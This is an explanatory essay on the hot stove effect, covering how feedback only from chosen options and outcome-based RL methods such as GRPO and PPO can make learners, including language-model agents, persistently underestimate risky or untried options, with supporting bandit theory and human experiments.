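# Can outcome-based reinforcement learning make models systematically misjudge risky options?

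## Learning from chosen outcomes, and how language models are trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Developers of large language models use it heavily, and much of that training is outcome-based, meaning that the score depends only on how an attempt ends, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known one.

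Suppose a coding agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, can fix a certain kind of bug either by editing the file by hand or by running a refactoring tool that is hard to operate. It runs the tool twice, fails both times and stops using it. The tool may be bad, or it may work as often as editing by hand and the agent was unlucky. If the agent was unlucky, it will keep underestimating the tool, because it will never collect the results that would correct the mistake. Researchers call this lasting underestimation the hot stove effect. The question is whether outcome-based training produces such errors in language models regularly enough to distort how they treat risky options.

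### Payoff, variation and risk attitude

An option is anything a learner can choose, such as an action, a strategy, a tool call, or answering a question rather than abstaining (declining to answer, usually for a fixed reward). Suppose one option pays 0 for certain and another pays +1 or −1, each with probability one half. Both have an expected payoff of 0, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They differ in variance, the expected squared distance of the payoff from its average, which is 0 for the sure payment and 1 for the gamble. A risky option is one whose payoff varies, and the fair comparison for it is a safe option with the same expected payoff.

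A risk-neutral learner chooses by expected payoff alone. It is indifferent between these two options, but would take the gamble if the prize for winning rose from 1 to 1.01. A risk-averse learner accepts more variation in payoff only if the expected payoff is sufficiently higher, while a risk-seeking learner accepts a lower expected payoff in exchange for more variation.

Gambles with the same expected payoff and variance can still have different shapes. A gamble that pays +3 one time in ten and loses a third of a point the other nine times also has an expected payoff of 0 and a variance of 1, but it is lopsided, with frequent small losses and a rare large gain. Statisticians call this positive skew. Its mirror image, with frequent small gains and a rare loss of 3, has negative skew.

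An observer can't tell from a learner's refusal of the even gamble why it refused. The learner may correctly value the gamble at 0 but be averse to variation, or it may be risk-neutral but wrongly value the gamble at −0.2. The second case is a misjudgement, a gap between an option's true value and the value the learner assigns to it. In a language model, the assigned value could show up in the model's choices, in value estimates learned during training, or in its answers when asked about it, and these may not agree.

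### Feedback from the chosen option only

Theorists study this kind of repeated choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces work on it back to 1933. In each round the learner picks one option, then receives and observes that option's payoff. What an unchosen option would have yielded, called its foregone payoff, stays hidden. The coding agent that edits by hand, for example, learns nothing about how the refactoring tool would have done. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with full feedback, where the learner sees after every round what all the options would have yielded, much as an investor who holds one share can still read the prices of the others.

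After one bad result, the learner does not know whether it was unlucky or the option is poor (*Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, 2020). Only further tries can settle that, and each one may lower its total payoff. Choosing an option to learn about it is called exploration, and choosing the one that looks best so far is called exploitation. A purely greedy learner, which always exploits, fails at the bandit problem, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses that failure to motivate deliberate exploration. One standard remedy, the UCB1 algorithm, adds a bonus to each option's average payoff. The bonus grows while the option goes unused, so even a bad option eventually gets another try.

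Training a language model on outcomes has the same structure. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe it as a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the learner sees some context (here the prompt) before choosing. Each complete answer is one choice. The number of possible answers is enormous, however, and unlike slot machines, they all depend on the same weights (the network's numerical parameters), so training on one answer also affects others.

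Clay and colleagues also show that learning depends heavily on which answers the model happens to produce. They rewarded models only for reproducing a particular line from a film. A model that started out producing the line about 3.5% of the time learned the task after 40 training steps without improvement. A smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Model size differs between the two runs, so the starting probability may not be the whole explanation, but it does affect how often a model is rewarded. In eight attempts, a 3.5% answer turns up at least once about one time in four, and a 0.5% answer about one time in 25. They overcame this problem by replacing the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit for coming close.

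### From prompt to update

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The training system takes a prompt from a dataset, such as a mathematics question or a bug report.
2. The model makes several attempts at it. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random, so the attempts differ. Seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, the model is a policy. The probability with which it chose an option at the time is that option's propensity.
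3. A checking program scores each finished attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to such training, gives the unit test and the exact-match check as examples.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, an estimate of what attempts at this prompt usually earn. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
5. The algorithm changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Then the cycle starts again.

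Outcome-based reinforcement learning can train a model on the same few prompts hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author is still revising.

Algorithms that work in this way are policy-gradient methods. Their shared formula is

Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change in them, x is the prompt, y the attempt, r its reward and b the baseline. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to attempt y on prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The advantage, r − b, sets how far to move, and its sign decides whether to move towards the attempt or away from it. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged provided that b does not depend on the attempt itself. It serves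 to make the updates less noisy.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from the other attempts at the same prompt. DeepSeek introduced it to cut the cost of training a mathematics model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts. For attempt i in a group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

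Group normalisation means dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out this division.

The coding agent from the earlier example now makes eight attempts at one bug. It uses the refactoring tool in two of them, and both fail. It edits by hand in the other six, and three succeed. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484.

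| Attempts | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with the tool, failed | 0 | −0.375 | −0.775 |
| 3 by hand, succeeded | 1 | +0.625 | +1.291 |
| 3 by hand, failed | 0 | −0.375 | −0.775 |

Without the division, the advantages sum to −0.75 for the two tool attempts and +0.75 for the six manual ones, so the update pushes the policy away from the tool. But even if the tool works half the time, the same success rate as manual editing in this group, two attempts with it will both fail one time in four. GRPO also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so the decision to call the tool gets the full −0.375 even if the tool worked and a later typing error caused the failure.

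Dividing by the standard deviation matters most for lopsided groups. When one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. When four in eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of attempts succeed, the group's whole update is the average direction of the successes minus that of the failures, multiplied by p(1 − p) in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide, or by √(p(1 − p)) in GRPO, which does. This square root is the group's standard deviation, the "one number" in the title of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). A group with one success in eight therefore counts 44% as much as an evenly split one under Dr. GRPO, and 66% as much under GRPO.

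*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, treats that extra weight as a bias towards questions that are too easy or too hard. Lambert replies that prompts where only a few attempts succeed may be just the ones worth learning from. In both versions, if all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

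### Anchors, old data and learned values

Three further parts of the machinery bear on how a training run treats an option that it has begun to avoid.

The KL anchor is a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises expected reward minus β times that divergence, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. This discourages the policy from completely abandoning an option that the original model used often. Lambert reports that developers often switch the penalty off when training models for reasoning. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using mathematics agent with GRPO, also omits it, with the stated aim of helping exploration.

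On-policy training learns only from attempts that the current policy produced, as the mathematics of policy gradients assumes. Off-policy training also learns from other attempts, such as those of an earlier version of the model. In practice, training is often partly off-policy. Developers often take several update steps on one batch of attempts, and many run generation and training on separate machines, because waiting for a single answer of 100,000 tokens would leave the other machines idle. To correct for the mismatch, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method from which GRPO descends) and GRPO multiply by the importance ratio, which is the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. An output that had probability 0.10 at sampling and has 0.12 now gets a ratio of 1.2. Both methods also clip the ratio, so that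 an output stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the wanted direction. These corrections can't recover foregone payoffs, because an attempt that no policy made has no reward to reweight.

PPO learns value estimates and GRPO does not. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Its prediction just after the agent begins a tool call is in effect an estimate of that call's value, and it can be wrong. GRPO has no critic. It computes a new average reward for each group and then discards it, so a misjudgement of the tool can persist only in the policy's weights.

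Neither design is better on every task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language-model agents with both PPO and GRPO. PPO stayed stable for longer in a bandit task and a box-pushing puzzle, while GRPO did better on Frozen Lake, a game in which moves have random results. Wang and colleagues suspect that this randomness made it hard for PPO's critic to estimate the value of a position.

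### Learning in the weights and learning in context

"The agent fails twice and stops using the tool" can describe two different processes. In the first, both failures happen within one conversation. The model reads the error messages before choosing its next step and responds to them, but its weights do not change. This is in-context learning. It normally ends with the conversation, because a new one starts without the error messages and the model is as likely to use the tool as it was before the failures.

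In the second process, the failures happen during training, and an update lowers the probability that the model calls the tool. This change persists in every later conversation, including those with no trace of the failures, and the model may have no way to report why it avoids the tool.

Training an agent involves both at once. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step training, where one response ends the episode, from agentic training, where the model acts, sees what happened and acts again. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the agent had up to five turns per attempt and chose each action based on everything that had happened earlier in the attempt. The policy was then updated using the attempt's total reward. Such training can therefore also change how a model reacts to failure in context. If the agent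 scores better when it gives up on a tool after one error than when it persists, it learns to give up early, and it may do the same with tools it never encountered in training.

### How common such training is

By 2026 reinforcement learning had become a main part of building a leading model. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement learning environments (tasks packaged with a way to score them) as central to how the leading laboratories train. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. Lambert documents a common recipe in which a developer trains separate specialist models, each with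 extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then merges their skills into one model. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten each.

Rewarding only bare outcomes is less common than these figures might suggest. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, notes that developers now mix checkable results with scoring rubrics and other kinds of reward, and rarely separate them cleanly. A richer reward can score a near miss above a hopeless attempt, where a bare outcome reward would give both 0. But the model still receives reward only for the attempts it makes.

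## The hot stove effect: why avoided options stay underestimated

The name comes from Mark Twain, who wrote in 1897 about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on a hot one again. In Fujikawa's retelling, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, the cat also avoids cold stoves. Denrell and March (2001) developed this into a theory of learning in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They argued that people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change because learners repeat whatever has worked, which leaves early underestimates uncorrected. Observers usually attribute both tendencies to temperament or culture.

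*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a handbook chapter, uses restaurants as its example. A diner whose first meal was better than usual comes back and learns that the food is normally worse, but one whose first meal was unusually bad stays away and goes on thinking the restaurant is poor. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates.

### Unlucky options and unpractised options

Denrell and March found that learning is biased against both risky and new options. The mechanism is similar, but the learner makes a different mistake in each case.

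A risky option can look bad through bad luck. For example, a refactoring tool that works half the time might fail on its first two tries. If an agent then rates the tool as useless, it underestimates how well the tool works now. More tries would bring the estimate closer to the truth without changing the tool's 50% success rate.

A new option can look bad because the learner has not practised it. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds with the tool 20% of the time at first and would succeed 80% of the time after a hundred uses, while editing by hand works 50% of the time. Two early failures are now likely, and an estimate of 20% is correct when the agent makes it. If the agent gives up, its success rate with the tool stays at 20%, and reanalysing the early tries would not reveal what practice could have achieved. The same thing would happen without any luck if an option gave a reward of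 exactly 0.2 on early tries and more on later ones.

A better estimate of present worth would therefore rescue an unlucky option but not an unpractised one, which needs the practice itself.

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that even a learner with foresight can neglect options it hasn't practised. The paper compares options of identical expected value, some of which give high rewards at first and decline with practice, while others give low rewards at first and improve. A learner following an optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation still comes to prefer the options that start high. This preference is not a mistake, because the learner would lose more reward by searching for every option that improves than it would gain from finding them all.

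The mathematics below deals with luck alone, so the option's payoff distribution stays the same however often the learner tries it.

### Two draws, then ten or one

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a simple model in which an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs and averages them. If the average is positive, it draws ten more, and if not, it draws one more. Its final estimate is the plain average of all twelve or three payoffs. The learner never abandons the option completely, and it weights good and bad payoffs equally.

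The average of the first two payoffs misses 0 by 0.564 on average, whether it lands above or below. After a lucky start (above 0), ten more draws follow, each with an expected value of 0. The first two payoffs are then two of twelve, so a sixth of the error remains and the expected final average is +0.094. After an unlucky start (below 0), they are two of three, so two thirds of the error remains and the expected final average is −0.376. The two starts are equally likely, so the overall expectation is (0.094 − 0.376)/2 = −0.141.

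Most learners also end up with an average below 0. Those with a lucky start take ten new draws, which can easily outweigh the two old ones, and 37% of them finish below 0. Those with an unlucky start take only one new draw, which lifts just 20% of them above 0. Half the learners start each way, so 40% of all learners start low and stay low, and 18.5% start high and fall below 0, for a total of 58.5%. Denrell reports 58.7%, and 58.3% when the standard deviation is 5. The exact share is the same for every standard deviation, so the small differences are probably simulation noise.

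The general formula allows for k first draws, followed by h further draws if their average exceeds a cutoff c and l further draws if it does not. With a standard deviation of σ,

E[final average] = − [σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] · e^(−c²k / 2σ²)  (1)

The direction of the bias depends only on whether h is larger than l. With two first draws, a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 0, equation (1) gives these values:

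| Further draws after a low start | Further draws after a high start | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −0.235 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.141 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.034 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | +0.141 |
| 1 | unlimited | −0.188 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −0.005 |

With the cutoff at 0, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation (σ). Raising σ from 1 to 5 lowers the expected average from −0.141 to −0.705, and an option with no variation has no bias. A learner that applies the same rule to two options with equal expected payoffs will therefore, on average, underestimate the riskier, more variable option to a greater degree.

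The bias also depends on the cutoff, which can stand for the value of a rival option. It is largest when the two options are equally good. If the rival is better by one standard deviation, the expected average is only −0.052, because nearly every learner then falls below the cutoff and takes the small sample, regardless of its early luck. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about competing options in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, where an early result causes the most bias when it can change what the learner samples next. A longer first trial also reduces the bias. With twenty first draws instead of two, the expected average is −0.025.

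### How long the bias lasts

Denrell notes that the bias disappears in the long run as the number of samples grows. In the table, however, extra draws reduce the bias only when they follow a bad start. After a good start they make it worse, up to a limit of −0.188 if a bad start is still followed by only one more draw. A learner that has dropped an option can keep choosing among the others forever without improving its estimate of that option.

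*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives the same condition in a general form. An option's average payoff converges on its true value if the learner never stops drawing that option. It is not enough for the average number of draws across learners to grow without limit. In the paper's counterexample, a learner draws an option once, abandons it permanently if the payoff was extreme in either direction, and otherwise keeps drawing it forever. The average number of draws across learners then grows without limit, but if "extreme" means the outermost 5% of payoffs, one learner in twenty is permanently left with a badly wrong estimate.

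Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy learner to measure how long the bias can last. With two options worth 1 and 0.75 and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the learner's averages were still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds. They also tested lil' UCB, which adds an exploration bonus as UCB1 does. With three options, lil' UCB soon stopped underestimating the best one, while the greedy learner's estimate of it levelled off below the true value. Both algorithms could underestimate inferior options for a long time.

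### The general result

Denrell proves that, for any payoff distribution, the expected final average lies below the option's true value if the number of further draws rises with the first average, and above it if the number falls as the first average rises. The earlier results therefore don't depend on bell curves or on the jump from one further draw to ten.

The proof comes down to one line. Let w be the share of the final average that comes from the first draws, which was 1/6 after a lucky start and 2/3 after an unlucky one. The later draws are right on average, so any bias has to come from the first ones:

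bias = Cov(first average, w)

The covariance, Cov, is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. A learner that samples less after a bad start gives that start more weight in the final average. So the weight w is high when the first average is low, and their covariance is negative.

Two further theorems extend the result. The first shows that if the payoff distribution is symmetric with a single peak, more than half of all learners end up with an average below the true value. (The conference version of the paper, Denrell (2020), does not include this theorem.) If an option instead has frequent small gains and a rare large loss, most learners may never have experienced the loss and may rate the option too highly, even though the expected average is still too low. The second theorem covers learners that move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff,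 which gives recent payoffs more weight. These learners show the same downward bias if their starting estimate is accurate.

In earlier models of the hot stove effect, the learner avoided an option altogether after bad results. Denrell shows that the effect also arises when the learner only chooses the option less often, which is often more realistic. A firm that prefers graduates of one university still hires a few from another when the first cannot supply enough. An animal looking for one kind of plant comes across another along the way. Similarly, an agent may cut its use of a tool from a quarter of its attempts to a twentieth.

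Sampling more after a bad result than after a good one produces the opposite error. An inspector might retest a machine ten times if it does badly on its first trial, but only once if it does well. Ten retests largely correct a score that was low through bad luck, while one retest leaves much of the error in a score that was high through good luck. The inspector therefore overestimates the machines on average, by the +0.141 in the table if the other numbers are the same.

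Statisticians reached a matching result while studying how to analyse adaptively collected data, such as data from a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that look promising. Nie and colleagues assume two things about the procedure that chooses which option to sample next. If it picks an option, it would also have picked that option had its record been better and the same length. If it does not pick an option, that option's record does not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected value of an option's observed average never exceeds the option's true value. The two are equal only if the number of draws from the option does not depend on its results. With two options, the first condition is sufficient.

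Many standard algorithms meet both conditions, including greedy choice, its partly random variant epsilon-greedy, and lil' UCB. An exploration bonus can shrink the bias but does not reverse it. The bias can also lower the estimates of several options at once. When Nie and colleagues simulated choices among five options, at least three averages were too low in 66% of greedy runs and 74% of runs with lil' UCB.

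The bias can be invisible to someone who pools the data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derive this formula for a fixed option:

bias = − Cov(average, number of draws) / expected number of draws

Among 1,000 copies of Denrell's learner, about 500 have a lucky start and make twelve draws each, and about 500 have an unlucky start and make three each. The expected average of all 7,500 payoffs is exactly 0, the true value. The −0.141 arises because each learner averages only its own payoffs, so an estimate based on three draws counts as much as one based on twelve. An analyst who pooled every learner's records could therefore estimate the option's value correctly while most of the learners undervalued it.

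### Whether the learner is making an error

Unlike a plain average, a Bayesian learner's estimate accounts for how much evidence it rests on. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how good options tend to be, and updates it by the rules of probability, so a small sample moves its belief less than a large one. Denrell gives such a learner the same sampling rule as before, with two draws followed by either ten or one. The options' true values now vary around a mean of 0 with a variance of 1, and the learner uses this distribution as its prior.

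The bias disappears when averaged over all learners and options. Whatever rule rational learners use to decide how much to sample, their mean belief afterward equals the prior mean. If a learner expected further draws to raise or lower its estimate, it would already have adjusted it.

Even so, most of these learners end up with a belief below the prior mean. The share is 53.4% when payoffs have a variance of 1 around the option's true value, and 57.7% when the variance is 5. Most learners believe their option is worth less than 0, although they all know that this is true of only half of all options.

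The two results are compatible because the low beliefs are less extreme than the high ones. With a payoff variance of 5, a learner's belief is 37.5% of the average it observed after three draws and 71% after twelve. Learners with low beliefs have mostly made few draws, so their beliefs stay close to 0. A smaller number of learners with high beliefs further from 0 balances them out.

Denrell describes this majority as underestimating the option, but a belief below the prior mean of 0 can still be above the option's true value, since half of the options are worth less than 0. Even without adaptive sampling, the average Bayesian belief about a particular option can differ from its true value, because the prior pulls estimates toward 0. If both variances are 1 and an option is worth 5, for example, the expected belief after one draw is 2.5.

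Whether the hot stove effect is an error therefore depends on the learner. For a learner that relies on plain averages, it is a statistical bias, because the expected estimate is too low whatever the option's true value. For a Bayesian with an accurate prior, each belief is the best estimate the evidence allows. Individual beliefs can still be wrong, but on average they are neither too high nor too low. Counting how many learners avoid an option can show that pessimism is common, but not whether it comes from bad reasoning.

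The hot stove effect can persist even in people who know about it. Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, prove that people who process information perfectly and know how their sample came about can still form systematically biased judgments, provided that their search is "interested rather than disinterested". A diner, for example, has a stake in each meal, whereas a paid reviewer can return to a disappointing restaurant just to check their first impression.

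According to Denrell and March, a learner that adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory takes up more risky and new activities, which weakens the effect. But it also sticks for longer with options that really are bad. Some lasting underestimation may therefore be part of a sensible policy, especially where each further try takes a lot of resources.

### Loss aversion and biased processing

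Loss aversion can make a learner avoid a risky option even when it isn't missing any information. A loss-averse learner gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so it can refuse an even gamble that it values correctly.

One way to distinguish loss aversion from the hot stove effect is to show the learner the forgone payoff, which is what the gamble would have returned, each time it declines. Its estimate then keeps improving and the underestimation disappears, but loss aversion remains because it doesn't depend on a wrong estimate. Another test is to add 10 points to every payoff of every option. No outcome is then a loss in absolute terms, but a learner that compares averages will choose exactly as before, with the same hot stove effect.

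A learner might also process bad news in a biased way, for example by remembering failures more vividly or counting them twice. This learner would undervalue an option even if an experimenter fixed the number of tries in advance, whereas Denrell's averaging learner would then be right on average. A firm may underrate a particular university's graduates because of prejudice or motivated reasoning, but Denrell points out that it could also do so because it hired fewer of them after a disappointing start. Psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain part of people's risk aversion when they learn from experience.

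### Overestimating the option that looks best

A well-known bias runs in the opposite direction. When a decision-maker picks the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate will on average be too high, because an estimate is more likely to come out highest if its error is positive. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it is closely related to what statisticians call the winner's curse. For example, the largest of ten draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages about 1.5.

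In reinforcement learning, it appears as maximisation bias in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next situation. An estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to be the highest, and the error then passes back to the actions that lead to that situation.

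Avoidance can cause underestimation and selection can cause overestimation in the same data. The smallest example in Nie and colleagues shows how. A greedy learner tries options A and B once each, then gives its third try to the one with the better result, or to A if they tie. Suppose each option succeeds half the time, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The four possible pairs of results from the first two tries are then equally likely.

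| First results | Third try | Expected average of A | Expected average of B | Expected average of the better-looking option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A succeeds, B fails | A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A fails, B succeeds | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both succeed | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

A and B each have a true value of 0.5, and the expected average for each is too low by 0.0625. But the expected average of whichever option looks better at the end is too high by 0.1875. This is possible because the better-looking option is A in some runs and B in others. The option that looks worse has an expected average of only 0.1875, less than half its true value.

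Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, who often want to know the value of an option they picked because it did well. They separate three influences on an option's average. Sampling more of what looks good pushes the average down. Choosing which option to report because it looks good pushes the reported average up, and so does stopping the experiment on a good result. For instance, if a person tosses a fair coin until the first head, the proportion of heads averages 0.69.

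When all three operate together, the net error can go in either direction. Shin and colleagues prove that when lil' UCB is used to find the best option, stopping once one option has clearly been drawn more often than the others, the average of the option it reports is too high. Anyone who then uses that option should expect it to do somewhat worse than its record. Continued use will reveal this overestimate, but an underestimate of a discarded option remains until somebody tries that option again.

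## From underestimation to risk attitudes: theory and human experiments

A learner that undervalues a gamble and picks whatever it values most will turn the gamble down. It then looks risk-averse, even though it doesn't dislike variable outcomes. James March showed this with simulations in *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996), where the same kind of learning could also lead to risk seeking.

A small example produces both. A learner tries two options once each and from then on picks the one with the higher average. One option pays 1 for certain. The other pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff is also 1. Nine learners in ten get nothing from their first gamble and never gamble again. Suppose instead that one option loses 1 for certain and the other has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10. Nine learners in ten lose nothing on their first gamble, so they keep gambling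 until they lose. After six tries, 53% of all learners are still gambling.

A learner that only compares averages is therefore cautious about gains and bold about losses. Psychologists have often found this pattern in people and attributed it to people's attitudes to risk. In the example, only 48% of learners are still gambling on losses after seven tries. Given enough rounds they all stop, because the running average of a gamble eventually falls below its true value.

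### Caution under an optimal policy

In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell showed that even a risk-neutral learner following the best possible learning policy can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same expected value and symmetric payoffs.

Suppose that in each of four rounds, a learner chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner doesn't know these odds. It starts out treating every probability of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so at first it expects 0 from the gamble too.

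The learner should gamble in the first round, because a win would make further gambles worthwhile. If it loses, its estimate of the chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so it would lose a third of a point on average by gambling again. A win on that second gamble would only raise the estimate back to 1/2, with two rounds left to benefit from it. The expected gain from those rounds is too small to make up for the expected loss, so the learner stops for good. If it wins the first round, it gambles in the second and third rounds, whatever happens in the second.

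The learner gambles in the last round only if it won the first round and at least one of the next two. This happens three times in eight, so 62.5% of such learners choose the sure payment in the last round, even though none of them dislikes risk or has miscalculated.

### How strong the preference becomes

Psychologists often describe people with a simpler learner. After each gamble, it moves its estimate Q part of the way towards the payoff it received:

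new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · payoff

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and a high rate means that recent payoffs dominate. The learner then gambles with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q − s)))

where s is the sure payoff. This is the softmax rule. When β is 0 the learner tosses a coin, and when β is very large it nearly always picks the option with the higher estimate.

If the gamble's payoffs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its expected payoff exceeds the sure one by d, the learner's long-run share of gambles is

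1 / (1 + exp[−βd + αβ²σ² / (2(2 − α))])  (2)

The second term in the square brackets comes from how long each estimate lasts. A learner whose low estimate makes it gamble one time in ten waits ten rounds on average for a new payoff, and its estimate doesn't change until then. If a higher estimate makes it gamble nine times in ten, the average wait is only 1.1 rounds. The learner therefore spends more time with low estimates than with high ones, even if both arise equally often.

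With equal expected payoffs, σ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2, the learner gambles in 34% of rounds. With α = 0.1 it gambles in 47%, because one bad payoff lowers the estimate less when updating is slow. *Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of learning in organisations, likewise finds that updating beliefs slowly helps a learner persist with good options when feedback is noisy, even if it rarely explores on purpose.

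The preference can also cost the learner money. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, apply Denrell's condition to a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner ends up preferring the sure payoff whenever α(β + 1) > 2. With α = 0.5, the threshold is β = 3, and at β = 7 equation (2) gives the gamble a long-run choice share of less than 1%, even though its mean payoff is 50% higher.

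### Skew, and seeing what the gamble would have paid

Denrell (2007) also showed that risk seeking can emerge if the gamble has negative skew, and that information about foregone payoffs increases risk taking. The learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2 illustrates both results. The table below gives the probability that it gambles when its starting estimate is 0, the sure option pays 0, and each gamble has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

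| Gamble | After one try | Long run, own payoffs only | Long run, foregone payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss: +1/3 nine times in ten, otherwise −3 | 53% | 23% | 53% |
| Bell curve | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| Rare gain: −1/3 nine times in ten, otherwise +3 | 47% | 41% | 47% |

After one try, the gamble with the rare loss is the most popular, because most learners have not yet experienced the loss. In the long run it is the least popular, because the loss, when it comes, pushes the estimate far down, and the learner then goes a long time without a payoff that could raise it. A rare gain pushes the estimate far up, but the learner keeps gambling and soon corrects the error.

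When the learner is shown foregone payoffs, it sees a new payoff from the gamble in every round, so overestimates and underestimates last equally long. With the bell curve, these errors cancel and the learner is indifferent. With the skewed gambles, a slight preference remains because this learner gives most weight to the last few payoffs, which usually don't include the rare one.

The long-run effect of skew is less certain than the effect of foregone payoffs. *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk* reports that simulated learners became weakly downside-risk seeking in the long run, whereas the softmax learner above avoids rare losses. The direction of the effect may depend on the learning rule and on which options compete.

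### Experiments that switch feedback on and off

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) compared the two kinds of feedback directly. In its experiment, 101 people played a beekeeper who met 16 varieties of cartoon bee, four times each, and decided each time whether to harvest honey. Harvesting from friendly bees earned the player 2 cents, and harvesting from dangerous ones lost 10. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features, such as stripes and double wings, as a quarter of the varieties did. One group saw the result only when they harvested, while the other also saw what each hive they avoided would have paid.

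In a later test without feedback, the group that had seen foregone payoffs chose correctly 81.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the group that had seen only the results of its own choices. On average, the first group estimated that 28.2% of hives were dangerous, and the second estimated 35.8%. The true figure was 25%. The difference in estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned.

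Each variety of bee always paid the same in this experiment, so the players' errors came from overgeneralising, not bad luck. Someone stung by a striped bee with double wings might decide that stripes were the problem, avoid every striped bee, and never find out that striped bees with single wings were harmless. Players who weren't shown foregone payoffs followed such one-feature rules more closely than players who were. Rich and Gureckis call this kind of lasting error a learning trap.

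They also simulated the task with a computer model of how people form categories. The model fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the hives it harvested, but escaped it when it got the same amount of feedback on hives picked at random. The trap was therefore caused by the model's control over which hives it got feedback on.

The simple version of the effect, with one gamble and some bad luck, is harder to find. Rich and Gureckis call it "surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings". Denrell considers the experimental support good, and also cites field data from finance in which the effect can explain executives' risk taking. The effect may be hard to produce partly because people explore more than a greedy learner does. In the first quarter of the bee game, players who had to harvest in order to learn harvested more often than the others, which suggests that they valued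 the information.

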